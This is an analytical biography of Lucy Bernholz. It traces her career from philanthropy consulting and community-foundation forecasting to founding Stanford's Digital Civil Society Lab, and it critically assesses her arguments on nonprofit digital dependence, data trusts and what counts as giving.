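# Lucy Bernholz: her career from philanthropy consulting to Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab

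## Philanthropy consulting and the idea of giving as an industry, 1990 to 2012

Lucy Bernholz is an American who trained as a historian and has worked in philanthropy, advised foundations and written about them since 1990. She founded the San Francisco consultancy Blueprint Research + Design, sold it in 2011 and stayed with the buyer, Arabella Advisors, through 2012. From 2014 to 2024 she was founding director of the Digital Civil Society Lab at Stanford University. *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society* (Bernholz, 2024), the sixteenth edition of her annual forecast, listed her as a senior research scholar at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS). She also writes the blog Philanthropy 2173.

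Philanthropy is the use of private resources for public benefit. The word usually brings to mind tax-deductible gifts of money to charities, but Bernholz also applies it to other forms of giving, such as neighbours organising to help one another. A foundation holds private money and grants it to others for public purposes. Much of that money goes to nonprofits, which cannot legally distribute profits to owners and are often exempt from tax in the United States. Civil society is broader, covering the ways people act together for shared purposes outside government and business, from registered charities to groups with no legal form.

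Bernholz took a BA in history at Yale in 1985, according to Our State of Generosity's *Lucy Bernholz*, a profile from a project on Michigan philanthropy. She then took a master's degree and a doctorate at Stanford, where she specialised in the history of education and studied the history of foundations. In *Two great books from 2010*, a post on her blog, Bernholz (2010) wrote that the question "What is public, what is private and who decides?" had shaped her dissertation and the twenty years of work around it. She wrote that she went into philanthropy because it let her think about private resources and public systems. The question comes up quickly when studying foundations and schools together, because a foundation that pays for something in a public school also brings in its donors' judgement.

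According to NCFP, an organisation for family philanthropy, Bernholz began working in the field in 1990. Early in her career she was a program officer at a community foundation, which pools gifts from many donors in one place and makes grants there. She developed and managed grants in areas ranging from the arts and historic preservation to health and community development, and supervised special initiatives on subjects such as citizenship and lesbian and gay community issues.

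### The firm and its work

By 2004 Bernholz was running her own company. Foundation trustees often have to choose what to fund in fields they know only slightly, and consultants sell them research and staff time. ThinkAdvisor's *Arabella Advisors Buys Blueprint, Expanding Philanthropic Services to West Coast* (2011) lists what Arabella offered such clients: strategy, vetting of potential grantees, grantmaking, evaluation and even management of the whole foundation. Bernholz's firm specialised more narrowly in information, helping foundations capture, use and share what they knew. She shared most of her professional thinking for free on the blog, which she said her consulting practice fed and supported.

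In 2004 two large private foundations, the Ford Foundation and the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, commissioned a forecast of the next twenty years for community foundations, which they had long supported. Bernholz wrote the resulting report, *On the Brink of New Promise* (2005), with Katherine Fulton and Gabriel Kasper of the Monitor Institute, a second consultancy that shared the commission.

The number of community foundations in the United States had grown from 250 in 1985 to about 750. Together they controlled more than $30 billion, though the fifty largest held 69 per cent of the assets. Despite this growth, people worried about competition from Fidelity Investments, a financial company. In 1991 it had opened a Charitable Gift Fund, through which customers could set money aside for charity and direct it to causes later. Donors had relied on community foundations for much the same service,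 but Fidelity charged less, and by 2005 its fund had brought in over $3 billion.

The consultants began with about twenty leaders of the field at a conference in Toronto. Over the next eighteen months they held more than twenty meetings and workshops and dozens of interviews, drawing on more than 300 people in all. They counted how many community foundations had started in each year since 1914 and used the count to divide the field's history into periods. They mapped its competitors using Michael Porter's "five forces", a business strategy framework covering an industry's suppliers, customers and possible substitutes as well as its existing rivals. Then they wrote seven scenarios, short invented histories that look back from 2025. In one of them, Congress has repealed the estate tax, inheritances no longer support charity as they did, and several local organisations pool their efforts to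 survive.

Scenarios of this kind test a plan against futures its owners have not considered. They are not predictions, so they cannot be scored as right or wrong. The choice of informants is a more serious limit. The paper lists nearly everyone who advised on it, and they are overwhelmingly staff of foundations and their associations, or other consultants. Very few came from the organisations that receive the grants, and those people might have had their own view of what a community foundation was for.

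Bernholz and colleagues concluded that community foundations would almost certainly fail if they competed to process donations, because they were caught between cheap mass providers and expensive personal advisers. A mutual fund company could not so easily copy their local knowledge or their standing to lead in their communities. Bernholz and colleagues therefore advised boards to judge success by what had improved in the community rather than by the size of the endowment, to take positions on difficult local issues, and to work with other funders, which in some regions would mean merging with them. In their view, this wave of consolidation "cannot be stopped". Their model was Italy's Cariplo Foundation, which had worked with a software company to build one web-based system for many small community foundations. Each foundation kept its own records and made its own decisions, while the common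 format allowed the records to form a national database.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Community Funds Urged to Make Big Changes to Survive* relayed the warning to people working in philanthropy. The Mott Foundation gave the firm another $130,000, for October 2005 to April 2007, to spread the report, write a discussion guide and keep watching for new trends. Years later, in the Monitor Institute's *List of Contributors* to a follow-up project, staff thanked Bernholz and Fulton for helping them see community foundations as part of a much larger landscape. That is real influence, although neither Mott nor Monitor is a disinterested source, since Mott had paid for the report and Monitor had co-written it. The field did move in the direction the report recommended. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Community Foundations in the United States* traces a turn toward community leadership,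 but adds that many community foundations, past and present, have been less a means of popular accountability than a more flexible version of traditional philanthropy.

### Philanthropy as an industry

The report took an argument Bernholz had already made about all foundations and applied it to one kind. In *Creating Philanthropic Capital Markets*, Bernholz (2004) called for a broad redesign of the "philanthropy industry". She looked at the whole system, including the associations that foundations join, the rules they work under and the services they rely on, whereas most advice to donors is about how a single foundation could choose better grants.

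When a foundation commissions research on a problem or evaluates a nonprofit and then files the results away, the next donor has to start from nothing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Revising Structures for Philanthropic Giving* (2004) summarised a proposal that foundations open their research and evaluations to one another and to individual donors. Sharing is a courtesy when one foundation does it, but across an industry it keeps donors from paying repeatedly for the same information.

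The "market" is the set of channels through which the money travels. In ordinary finance, a capital market connects people who have savings with enterprises that need them, through banks, exchanges and published accounts. Bernholz wanted a counterpart for public purposes. In December 2010 she defined "markets for good" as "the mix of financial mechanisms that move private resources to public goods". The mix includes gifts and impact investing, in which the investor wants a social benefit as well as a financial return. A reviewer of her first annual forecast, in Grantmakers in the Arts' *Philanthropy and Social Investing*, listed social mutual funds and social investment exchanges among the newer examples she described, and noted her caution that no standard measures of success yet existed.

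That gap weakens the comparison with finance. An investor can compare two companies by their returns, but a donor choosing between a clinic and an orchestra has no common unit of measure. Shared evaluations are useful but do not supply one.

In *Creating Philanthropic Capital Markets: The Deliberate Evolution*, Bernholz held that people inside philanthropy could steer an evolution that was already under way, as Fidelity had shown. In the chapter headings, she proposed using knowledge as a common resource, promoting hybrid organisations and strategies, rebuilding the industry's infrastructure, and looking for the points where a small push would have the most effect. The closing chapter adds new sources of revenue and leadership for the industry as a whole. In 2010 she gave a good reason why this would take deliberate effort, describing philanthropy as fragmented and donor-directed by design.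 A foundation loses no customers by working alone, so cooperation has to wait until someone leads it and pays for it.

In 2004 Bernholz had been asking foundations to share their information as a matter of policy, and by the end of the decade technology had made this easier. Bernholz, Skloot and Varela (2010), in *Disrupting Philanthropy*, argued that digital networks were changing how foundations set strategy and measured results. The paper was commissioned by the Center for Strategic Philanthropy and Civil Society at Duke University, where Edward Skloot was director and Barry Varela was on the staff. Anyone with an internet connection could now use large databases and tools for turning them into maps and charts. The Mott Foundation, for instance, published its grants as a data stream that outsiders could map or compare with public figures, as Bernholz explained in an article for Alliance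 magazine. The foundation could do this as a by-product of keeping its records.

The paper also covered the "long tail" of giving, the ordinary donors whose gifts Bernholz put at roughly $225 billion a year in total. Better information would help these donors find and compare causes only if they could get it and use it, and the paper acknowledged that unequal access and capacity still shut out many individuals and institutions. Phil Buchanan, who ran the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations on their performance, recommended the paper as a "must-read" in *Report Watch* (Buchanan, 2010).

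In May 2011 Arabella Advisors, a philanthropy consultancy with offices in New York, Chicago and Washington, bought Blueprint and made its San Francisco headquarters Arabella's first West Coast office. Bernholz became a half-time managing director at Arabella and expanded her role at Stanford PACS, according to Alliance magazine's *Arabella and Blueprint join forces in latest non-profit sector acquisition*. Salzburg Global's *Lucy Bernholz* lists her in the Arabella post through 2012. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Arabella has since dissolved, and that Republicans had frequently targeted it for years over its ties to the Democratic Party and liberal funders.

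### Market thinking and its critics

In her statement on the sale, Bernholz referred to "informed philanthropic investments that solve problems and bring about measurable change". Thirteen years later, in the 2025 edition of her forecast, she approvingly printed an attack on very similar language by Aaron Horvath, a Stanford colleague.

Horvath argues that over several decades, as governments cut welfare and inequality grew, wealthy donors took a larger part in public life. In his account, they admired markets and entrepreneurs, thought democratic institutions inefficient, and wanted civic organisations to prove their worth in measurable impact and social return. The more civil society adopted these ideas, he writes, "the more its critical functions fell into disrepair", and the results were loneliness, polarisation and fewer chances to take part in public life. One can imagine this happening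 to a tenants' association, which can report how many repairs it obtained but would struggle to report that forty people learned to run a meeting and disagree without falling out. If its funder paid only for repairs, the association might stop holding the meetings.

This is still unproven as a causal claim about a whole society. Horvath presents it as the starting insight for his research and doesn't test it in the passage. Elsewhere in the same edition, Bernholz quotes the historian Jill Lepore, who links a similar rise in loneliness and distrust to automated data processing, targeted messaging and other forces. Both could be right, but neither passage shows how much of the damage to attribute to donors who favored quantitative measures.

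Bernholz does not apply Horvath's criticism to her own earlier work, so the only evidence of whether she changed her mind is what she wrote at different dates. Some of it suggests that she never held the view he attacks. She defined her "market" as a set of channels for money, including gifts, and in the same month warned readers not to mistake philanthropy for a long-term, equitable source of funding. The 2005 report called for community foundations to use their freedom from "bottom-line pressures". Her language later became harsher. In *Confronting Philanthropy's Uncomfortable Truths*, Bernholz (2020) wrote that American markets, laws and governments concentrated harm on some communities by design. But she was referring to the economy at large, not to a system for sharing evaluations.

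Bernholz clearly changed her position on two points. In 2004 she was promoting hybrids, which mix charitable and commercial forms. By late 2024 she was resisting the blurring of sectors, citing OpenAI as a commercial enterprise seeking the trust that people place in nonprofits. She insisted that civil society must serve different purposes from business and government or there would be no need for it. She also conceded that foundations and nonprofits are "not a 'neat' industry", though the cover still read "The Annual Industry Forecast".

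In 2005, Bernholz and her co-authors noted that companies selling software to foundations and nonprofits were building enormous private databases on donors and grants. They saw this as competition and told community foundations to embrace commercial innovation before the chance passed. By 2024, she was considering the same practice from the perspective of the people whose data was stored, and she warned any nonprofit that kept its records on a company's servers: "Your organization is but a folder in their filing cabinet."

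## The Digital Civil Society Lab at Stanford, 2014 to 2024, and her position since

After leaving Arabella in 2012, Bernholz based her research at Stanford PACS. Around that time, Salzburg Global listed her as a visiting scholar there. Data-Pop Alliance, in another early biography, described her as a research scholar who was "helping to launch the Digital Civil Society Lab". The Lab opened in 2014 as part of Stanford PACS. She led it, and by its later years she was a senior research scholar.

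In her short history of the Lab, Bernholz places its launch just after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had given journalists documents in 2013 that showed how widely the US government was monitoring its own citizens and people abroad. But in an interview for *Where Civil Society and the Digital World Collide* (Yoon, 2021), Bernholz traced the idea for the Lab to 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision gave corporations much more freedom to spend on elections. While most people worried about the effect on campaigns, Bernholz expected the money to reach charities too, because American law draws only a blurry line between charitable and political activity. She wrote that nonprofits would end up laundering it. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist she had known since her doctorate, read the piece and called to ask what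 they were going to do about it.

They spent the next year or so talking about that line and about digital systems, which many people still expected to be good for democracy. Bernholz told Yoon that she had carried the question behind her dissertation from schools into digital systems, where people meet in places that companies own and governments can watch. Snowden's disclosures in 2013 mainly gave the two of them an audience. Before then, she recalled, people thought they were "just a bunch of grumps".

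They also thought universities had left a gap in internet research. The centres they knew of, at Stanford and elsewhere, studied how digital systems affected businesses or governments, and they could not find one that concentrated on civil society.

Bernholz's title varies between sources. She called herself "director and co-founder" in 2021 and "founding director" after the Lab closed. Both titles fit her account that she and Reich set up the Lab and she ran it. LittleSis' *Donors to Common Recipients* reproduces undated text from her LinkedIn page with the title "Co-Director", which suggests that she shared the post at some stage, but it doesn't name another co-director. Reich was still close enough to the Lab in 2024 to sign the letter announcing its end.

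### What counts as digital civil society

In the Lab's Stanford seminar, digital civil society meant all the ways people can come together to make change in the digital age. The class studied three ways this activity relates to digital technology, which can easily overlap in a single campaign. People act using digital tools, as when organisers rely on mobile phones. Police can exploit the same phones with a stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast to pick up nearby handsets. People also act on digital systems, using platforms as meeting places where they gather under a hashtag or appear as avatars. Finally, they campaign about digital systems, for instance by fighting for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, or by trying to hold companies accountable for teenagers' suicides.

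Bernholz later made the broader claim that all civil society is digital civil society. She was already moving toward this view in February 2019, when she said in a Berlin keynote, as Stanford PACS reported, that broadband access, intellectual property and state surveillance were now part of civil society's agenda. *Integrated Advocacy*, a study from the Lab (Bernholz, Ozer et al., 2020), described how the field had widened. Groups such as the civil liberties organisation founded in 1990 to defend rights in "cyberspace" were at its centre. Electronic voting machines and news of surveillance then drew in groups with other concerns. In 2014, for example, Greenpeace helped to fly an airship over an NSA data centre in protest. The study argued that by 2020 public services depended on internet access and sensors covered so much of the physical world that digital policy affected even people who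 stayed offline.

That is a good argument for paying attention to digital policy, but if every choir and food bank belongs to digital civil society, the word "digital" no longer distinguishes one organisation from another. Bernholz and her colleagues needed that distinction for their own study, which compared "digital policy" organisations with "civil society" organisations and found large differences between them. Others have used the term more narrowly. A field study for Stiftung Mercator (2024), a German foundation, surveyed digital civil society in Germany with a particular focus on policy and advocacy, and treated it as a field that one can map.

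Her own definitions of digital civil society also differ. *Integrated Advocacy* describes it as "an aspirational sphere" in which people have the capacity to use, build and argue for digital systems that respect rights. In 2021 she told Yoon that it "kind of doesn't exist", since companies build nearly all the technology people use and governments monitor it. The term can describe an unrealised ideal and also include every existing association only if it has two senses. It can mean all civil society, since all of it now works under digital conditions, or only the very small part that has any control over those conditions. The first sense serves as a reminder of those conditions, but her argument about dependence requires the second, which still distinguishes some civil society from the rest.

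### The argument about dependence

A nonprofit could hardly operate without its documents, spreadsheets and databases, which contain sensitive facts about clients, donors and grantees. If it uses a commercial cloud service, a company keeps those records on its servers and manages them under its own rules. When the police ask for data, the company follows its own policies, whatever the nonprofit may have promised its clients. Bernholz thinks part of civil society's job is to counterbalance companies and resist governments that overreach, and she concludes that an organisation in this position is less able to do it.

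She put the point more strongly during the pandemic, when much of the sector had moved online. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Bernholz*, a set of notes on two of her talks, records her comparing technology companies to landlords whose tenants have few rights. According to the description of one talk, dependence was "obliterating any meaningful sense of an independent sector".

The premises about servers, rules and legal demands are plainly true of many organisations. The conclusion is harder to support, because an organisation exposed to pressure may not give in to it, and Bernholz does not measure how much independence nonprofits have lost. By late 2024 she was writing that dependence diminishes civil society's ability to act as a counterweight, which suits the evidence better than "obliterating" did. She also wrote that vendors had probably already used nonprofits' data to train AI systems. She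 gave no evidence for this, and whether it happened must depend on the vendor and the contract.

The danger also varies widely between organizations. If the police obtain a youth orchestra's files, the orchestra may suffer some embarrassment, but if they obtain an abortion provider's files in a country that restricts abortion, its patients could be prosecuted. Bernholz observes that groups working on the most contested issues tend to understand the problem best because they already expect opposition.

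Small groups can reasonably object that commercial products are cheap and familiar, and that they work. Bernholz and her colleagues supplied much of the evidence for this objection. They found that nonprofits were eager for low-cost technology and for gifts from the companies that sell it, and that companies often discount products they made for other markets. They also described a "vast graveyard" of software written for nonprofits and foundations, often open source, that had failed for lack of steady funding. One leader in public interest technology told them it was unrealistic to expect every nonprofit to hire a data scientist with a doctorate. A food bank with two employees might accept Bernholz's whole argument and still need a tool that works now to send its newsletter.

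Bernholz suggested that, instead of building its own system, the food bank could collect less data and delete what it no longer needed, which would cost little and leave less for anyone to seize. She thought funders who demanded detailed data from grantees should pay to keep it safe, which many did not do. She mentioned Signal for encrypted messages and Jitsi for video calls as existing alternatives. She also wanted nonprofits to campaign for public broadband because, she argued, subsidised private companies had failed to provide broadband for everyone.

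Bernholz based these suggestions on an argument about incentives. She told Yoon that companies will not sacrifice their profits, and that governments have the power to regulate but also a reason to watch people, so different kinds of technology will have to come from civil society. This explains who might want to build them but not who would pay, and the number of earlier attempts that failed suggests that money was the harder problem. Bernholz conceded in 2024 that the global infrastructure she had in mind did not exist. Her answer to the objection is therefore convincing for data that a group can do without, but weak for the systems it needs every day.

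Fine argues in *AI and Nonprofit Strategic Independence* that now is the time for nonprofits to build and customise the technology most important to their missions. If AI makes such software cheap to write, cost becomes a weaker objection. But Varela asks in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* whether AI companies' offers of free services and staff to nonprofits are too good to be true. A nonprofit that uses AI to replace a vendor's database could become dependent on the company that supplies the AI model.

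### What the Lab did

The Lab put much of its money and effort into people, supporting more than 40 practitioner fellows and 12 postdoctoral scholars over the decade, according to its closing letter, Stanford PACS's *Updates from the Digital Civil Society Lab* (2024). The practitioners came from working organisations, and the Lab gave them time, expertise and money to turn an idea into a prototype or a campaign. The Lab's *Practitioner Fellowship* lists a digital security exchange and online tools for understanding privacy regulations among the results. The Mott Foundation and the Schmidt Family Foundation's 11th Hour Project were among the funders. Bernholz wanted the practitioners' daily problems to shape what the scholars studied and taught. She told Yoon that she spent about half her time outside the university, with nonprofits and political actors.

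The Lab began teaching early. Stanford listed the seminar in its communication department, and the Lab let students propose their own classes, including some on digital security. Bernholz found that undergraduates knew a lot about bots and fake accounts but usually understood less about why democracies need civil society. The working adults in her workshops understood civil society's role in democracy but struggled to see why relying on a handful of software companies might be unwise.

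In 2021 the Lab also took over the Dark Patterns Tip Line, a website where people report dark patterns, interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. Activists had built it as an experiment, with no plan for keeping it going. Bernholz intended to use it in class and to look for dark patterns aimed at vulnerable people, such as payday loan borrowers, whom earlier research had neglected.

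The Lab ran Digital Impact, a free online collection of data governance tools for organisations that would never send anyone to Stanford. Data governance means an organisation's rules for what data it collects, who may use it, how it is protected and when it is deleted. Digital Impact presented managing data as a core capacity of any nonprofit, to be exercised in ways that serve its mission and respect the rights of the people it helps. Foundations and nonprofits in several parts of the world developed and donated the material, so a small charity could start from another organisation's policy instead of writing one from scratch. Bernholz had urged foundations to share in much the same way in 2004.

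Stanford PACS credited the Lab with helping thousands of nonprofits on six continents bring data governance into their work. The figure comes from a farewell letter, which doesn't separate organisations that changed what they did from those that only attended a workshop or downloaded a template. Bernholz later wrote that good resources of this kind were not well known and were costly to update.

### The study *Integrated Advocacy*

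The Lab's 2019 study examined how much ordinary civil society groups and digital policy specialists were already working together. Bernholz's co-authors included two fellows the Lab had chosen through an open competition: Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California and Kip Wainscott of the National Democratic Institute. The Mott Foundation funded the research.

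The team interviewed 31 people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It held twelve focus groups and workshops, none of them in Canada, and led sessions at nineteen other venues. It surveyed people in the United States who could not attend a workshop, and received 36 responses. The researchers also read organisations' public statements and mapped the policy issues each one worked on.

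In the interviews and survey, 17 of the 21 digital policy organisations had taken part in a campaign or coalition that included both kinds of organisation, compared with 18 of the 39 civil society organisations. The share among ordinary nonprofits was probably well below 18 in 39, because Bernholz and colleagues recruited through committed local hosts and sought out organisations already active in coalitions or connected to funders of digital policy work. They acknowledged that the sample was small and unrepresentative, that participants were more engaged than most, and that they themselves had assigned the two labels, which the organisations rarely used. Stanford PACS's *New Report Charts Path Forward for Digital Civil Society* (2020) made the less careful claim that organisations "nearly universally" knew that digital issues affected their work. People who had agreed to discuss those issues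 would mostly be expected to know this.

The interviews are more useful than the counts. Specialists worried mostly about companies and governments collecting personal information. People from civil society groups shared that concern but often asked about the data their own organisations held, and nearly half asked who owned it. The two groups also had trouble communicating. One participant described a meeting where the organisations began to understand each other only after two days, as everyone was preparing to leave. The associations that represent nonprofits were not much help. Only one, the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, had made a sustained commitment to digital policy, and conference sessions elsewhere often just promoted commercial products.

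The leading example of success was San Francisco, which in 2019 became the first American city to ban its government from using facial recognition for surveillance. More than a hundred organisations had joined the campaign, including groups working on immigration, homelessness and workers' rights. The case is strong but not independent, since the report credits Ozer's own organisation with a central part in the coalition. In a British example, groups disagreed when Parliament considered making social media companies legally responsible for harm to users. Children's safety groups largely welcomed the idea, while some privacy and free speech advocates thought it too vague and likely to suppress lawful expression. Better contact would help such groups understand their disagreement, but they would still want different laws.

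Bernholz and colleagues recommended long-term, flexible funding and different help for groups at different stages. Established coalitions needed enough money to outlast a single campaign and teach others. Groups that were ready to join needed introductions and somewhere to meet. Most groups knew only that digital policy affected them somehow, and they needed basic training and help with their own data.

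The researchers also reported that no one called for more technical staff inside organisations, and that civil society groups did not raise data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of other people, as a priority. Data trusts were one of the Lab's main interests, and the closing letter listed them among its achievements. They may still be a good idea, but in 2019 the demand for them seems to have come from scholars and foundations.

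### Closure and her position since

In late 2024, Bernholz wrote that the Lab and her annual forecast had made some progress, "but not enough". She cited practical research, several academic books, better practice at individual organisations and a few funders who had changed how they worked with grantees. The name "digital civil society" had also caught on, but without the understanding behind it. Most organisations still did not treat dependence on digital systems as a leading concern, and conferences and training programmes for nonprofits still rarely covered digital safety as part of what makes an organisation effective. Her own study five years earlier had similar findings and included a call for sustained support from funders.

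On 4 September 2024 Stanford PACS announced that the Lab would reduce its work over the coming academic year and close in June 2025. Bernholz and Reich both signed the letter, which attributed the decision to the departure of several key leaders and a "strategic reinvention" under way at Stanford PACS, and added that no research initiative is meant to last forever. It did not mention a shortage of money. Bernholz dates the closure to 2024, the year her directorship ended, but some of the work continued after that. In its *Impact Report 2024-25*, Stanford PACS described a final group of practitioner fellows still working on projects about data sovereignty and digital accountability. Angèle Christin, a faculty affiliate, led a new speaker series on technology, culture and power.

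Bernholz stayed at Stanford PACS as a senior research scholar. Early in 2025 she hosted three online conversations with partner organisations about her new forecast, including one on mutual aid. She also edited the collection *AI and Assembly* with the Lab's former director of research. In July 2025, the publisher's page for Nothias and Bernholz (2025), in that collection, listed her as a senior research scholar and said she had been the Lab's founding director. No later dated statement of her position, from 2025 or 2026, has come to light.

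Several online biographies of her are out of date. The Council on Foundations and Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity still list her as the Lab's director, and the Center's page describes a book she published in 2021 as forthcoming.

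## Books on philanthropy, technology and democracy, with Rob Reich and others

During her years at the Lab, Bernholz wrote a book for general readers and co-edited two academic collections with Rob Reich, a philosopher who founded the Lab with her. Political theorist Chiara Cordelli joined them as co-editor of *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies* (2016), and Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who wants to open government to ordinary citizens, joined them for *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory* (2021). Reich's own books include *Just Giving* (2018), on why philanthropy is failing democracy and how it could do better (Stanford University, *Rob Reich*).

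Bernholz's chapters in the two collections are about real organisations and the laws they work under. Political theorists ask what could justify a form of power, and Bernholz added a historian's interest in how particular organisations came to exist. She also knew from years of consulting how foundations and boards work in practice.

### Private power over public goods

A foundation can decide which public problems deserve attention, and voters cannot remove its trustees. Taxpayers share the cost, since donors can usually deduct their contributions. Tomei, a former director of the Nuffield Foundation in Britain, reviewed the 2016 book for Alliance magazine and found that it returns throughout to the question of how far this private power is compatible with the values of a liberal democracy. The contributors, from several disciplines, debated one another's drafts over eighteen months. A few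 large foundations paid for the meetings.

Reich's chapter offers two arguments for foundations, which Glass (2017), in *Book Review*, calls pluralism and discovery. Foundations can pay for a wider variety of public goods than a government would choose, and they can support innovation. Reich concludes only that democracies may permit foundations and that a role for them is defensible. Other contributors are stricter. Ryan Pevnick would confine philanthropy to cultural goods. Cordelli objects that donors who have already gained a tax benefit also get to decide alone which people and causes deserve help.

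Bernholz approached the question through the Digital Public Library of America (DPLA), a nonprofit that connects the digitised collections of American libraries and makes them easier for anyone to use. *Designing nonprofits for the digital age* (Bernholz, 2016), a summary of her chapter, describes the pressures that led to the DPLA. In 2004 Google announced at the Frankfurt Book Fair that it planned to digitise the world's knowledge. Major university libraries let the company scan their books, while opponents sued. Over the next few years, some librarians who had welcomed the project began to worry about a company deciding who could see the scans, what to censor and which books to prioritise. The Library of Congress was the obvious public alternative, but its leaders did not want the job. Robert Darnton, then Harvard's librarian, called for a national digital library, and he and his colleagues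 began designing one and raising the money.

The DPLA's founders chose to form a nonprofit because they distrusted the company and could not persuade the government to act. They then spent a year imagining a governing structure as decentralised as the internet, but it proved impractical because they had to raise money from foundations and account for it under nonprofit law. The DPLA ended up with an ordinary board and staff. It kept some of the original openness through wikis, public conference calls, task forces that invited the public to their meetings, and hundreds of community representatives.

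This is a practical defence of private money, which paid for a public resource that the government would not provide and that many librarians did not want a company to control. The defence depends on comparison with those alternatives, so it would be weaker in a country whose national library was doing the work. The question of power also remains partly open, because joining a conference call gives people much less power than being able to remove the board.

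Reviewers mostly admired the collection but disagreed about how readable it was. Tomei found it accessible. Stutts (2017), who studies foundations at Virginia Commonwealth University, called it cohesive but occasionally so dense that only "the most resolute readers" would manage it, and thought Bernholz's chapter was more hopeful than the others. Glass, who advises foundations, complained that all the examples were American, that the book had no conclusion, and that none of the contributors explained how philanthropy could become more democratic. The last complaint is a little unfair to Bernholz, who had described one organisation trying to do this, although her example, a new library full of volunteers, is an easier case than an established foundation whose donor still expects to choose the grants.

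### Associations that hold data

For the 2021 collection, Bernholz, Landemore and Reich asked contributors how digital technology affects democracy and how democratic ideas could improve the design of technology. The editors thought networked technology had reopened some of the oldest questions in political theory, including who governs and who counts as a member of a self-governing people. In her chapter, Landemore considers how online tools could support much larger public meetings and panels of randomly chosen citizens.

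Bernholz's chapter, "Purpose-Built Digital Associations", is about American nonprofits that manage digital data for public benefit. She had been working on the subject for years. In a 2016 blog post, *Redesigning civil society organizations*, she argued that existing institutions had been built around gifts of time and money, and that data were different enough to need new ones. On her blog, she named Wikipedia, Creative Commons, Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Internet Archive as the first models.

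Bernholz found that nonprofits working with data commonly relied on licences or contracts governing its use. A food bank can spend a $100 donation only once, and charity law requires it to spend the money on its charitable purposes. But a medical charity given a copy of someone's health records can pass them to fifty research teams and still have them, so it matters more what each team may do with its copy, which a licence or contract usually settles. Bernholz concluded that intellectual property and data protection law were increasingly defining a sector that corporate, tax and charity law had defined before.

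This is more convincing than her description of data in the 2016 post as "nonrival and nonexcludable". Data are nonrival, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. But it is often easy to exclude people from data, for example with a password. Licences are useful partly because somebody has the right to refuse access.

In *Reimagining Philanthropy*, Bernholz (2020) described how a data trust might work. Volunteers testing a Covid-19 vaccine could put the rights to their data in a trust and appoint trustees who resembled them in age, race, gender and where they lived. The trustees could then let medical researchers use the data but refuse the police and immigration authorities. She pointed out that older legal forms had also begun as bargains. The nonprofit corporation came out of nineteenth-century negotiations between investors and state governments, and the modern foundation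 out of a political compromise over the Rockefeller Foundation. This history is a good argument for trying something new. It is less certain that the trust would protect the data from the state, because a private agreement binds the researchers who sign it but may not stop a court order.

Süß (2022), a political theorist at the London School of Economics, called the collection original and important but thought it neglected the power that comes from owning, designing and controlling technology. Süß argued that better privacy rules and more transparency would not go far enough. The criticism covers the whole volume, but its main example is a chapter by Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, who want internet companies to design platforms that help users behave as citizens. It applies less well to Bernholz, whose argument about digital dependence starts from who owns the servers.

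### What ordinary people count as giving

Stutts had noticed that the 2016 collection paid little attention to gifts from households, although these make up most giving. Bernholz's *How We Give Now* (2021) is about these gifts. She told Inside Philanthropy, in *7 Questions for Lucy Bernholz*, that many books about philanthropy were for wealthy people and professionals, and she wanted to know what "the rest of us" were doing.

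In 2019, Bernholz and her team held thirty "mapping conversations" around the United States, according to a review in Alliance magazine by Heller, a philanthropy adviser. They met people in living rooms, church basements and libraries, and spoke with them in several languages. Stanford students spent the summer travelling for the research. The conversations began with a question about how people gave to make the world a better place. Heller wrote that participants needed some prompting before they mentioned anything except money. Then they talked about volunteering at a library or for a political campaign, paying for a nephew's schooling, and raising money online so that a colleague could afford medicine for a rare disease.

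The prompting makes the results harder to interpret, because it may have reminded people of things they already thought of as giving or shown them what the researchers hoped to hear. Thirty conversations can show a wide range of habits but not how common each one is.

Two of the findings surprised Bernholz. People talked a great deal about looking after relatives and neighbours, which she called "mutual aid lite", and most felt they owed their giving to others and did not regard it as voluntary. She also told Yoon that the young people her students met were unimpressed by donating through text messages or buying one pair of shoes instead of another. They wanted a meaningful relationship with the people they were helping. Bernholz thought the conversations had almost foreshadowed the spread of mutual aid groups during the pandemic, though she admitted she had not gone looking for it.

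Pearson (2022) recounts in *Money, time, and data* how the book opens with Bernholz's trip to the doctor. A digital assistant at the surgery asked for her health information, a fundraiser stopped her in the street, and a drugstore cashier asked her to help cure cancer. More requests arrived by email on the bus and in envelopes waiting at home. Bernholz calls this the "givingscape". She rejects the common claim that apps and crowdfunding sites have democratised giving, because anyone could always give and the new products give donors no new power. They are also businesses that must cover costs or make a profit, and they often make it harder to find out where the money goes.

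### What the word leaves out

Bernholz defines giving to include money, time and data, which people can give through mutual aid, politics, shopping and investments as well as through charities. This definition may be too broad, since even choosing a retirement fund can qualify as giving.

A customer might pay $20 for a bag of coffee from a company that trains former prisoners. If similar coffee costs $15 elsewhere, the extra $5 looks like a gift and the rest like shopping. If the prices are the same, the customer has given up nothing, although the choice still sends money to a good cause. Bernholz's definition would cover the choice in both cases, because it depends on what people are trying to do, not on how much they give up. Similarly, a patient who lets researchers study a scan has given them something, but a company whose app collects the same patient's location under terms that nobody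 reads has taken that data. So the definition excludes most shopping and most of the data that companies hold.

The nephew's school fees are a harder case because they are meant to help someone, but the main benefit stays in the family, and philanthropy is normally for a wider public. Bernholz also cannot exclude payments just because people feel obliged to make them, since her participants felt obliged to do much of what she counts. And payment records don't show whether the purpose was good. Fifty dollars sent through Venmo might be help for a sick friend or half of a restaurant bill. This is a difficulty for her because in *Reimagining Philanthropy* she wanted new rules on which kinds of giving count and better ways to measure them. Her definition works well in a conversation, where people can explain themselves, but a statistician or a tax office would need a narrower one.

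She is more selective about what makes giving good. According to Pearson, Bernholz thinks people give most fully when they do it with others, act on clear moral and political values, and help to shape the society they want. A donation at the supermarket checkout does poorly by this standard. Bernholz tried to trace where such donations went and found it hard. She suspected that a company often decides in advance how much to give and then collects the sum from its customers. She advised giving directly to the charity.

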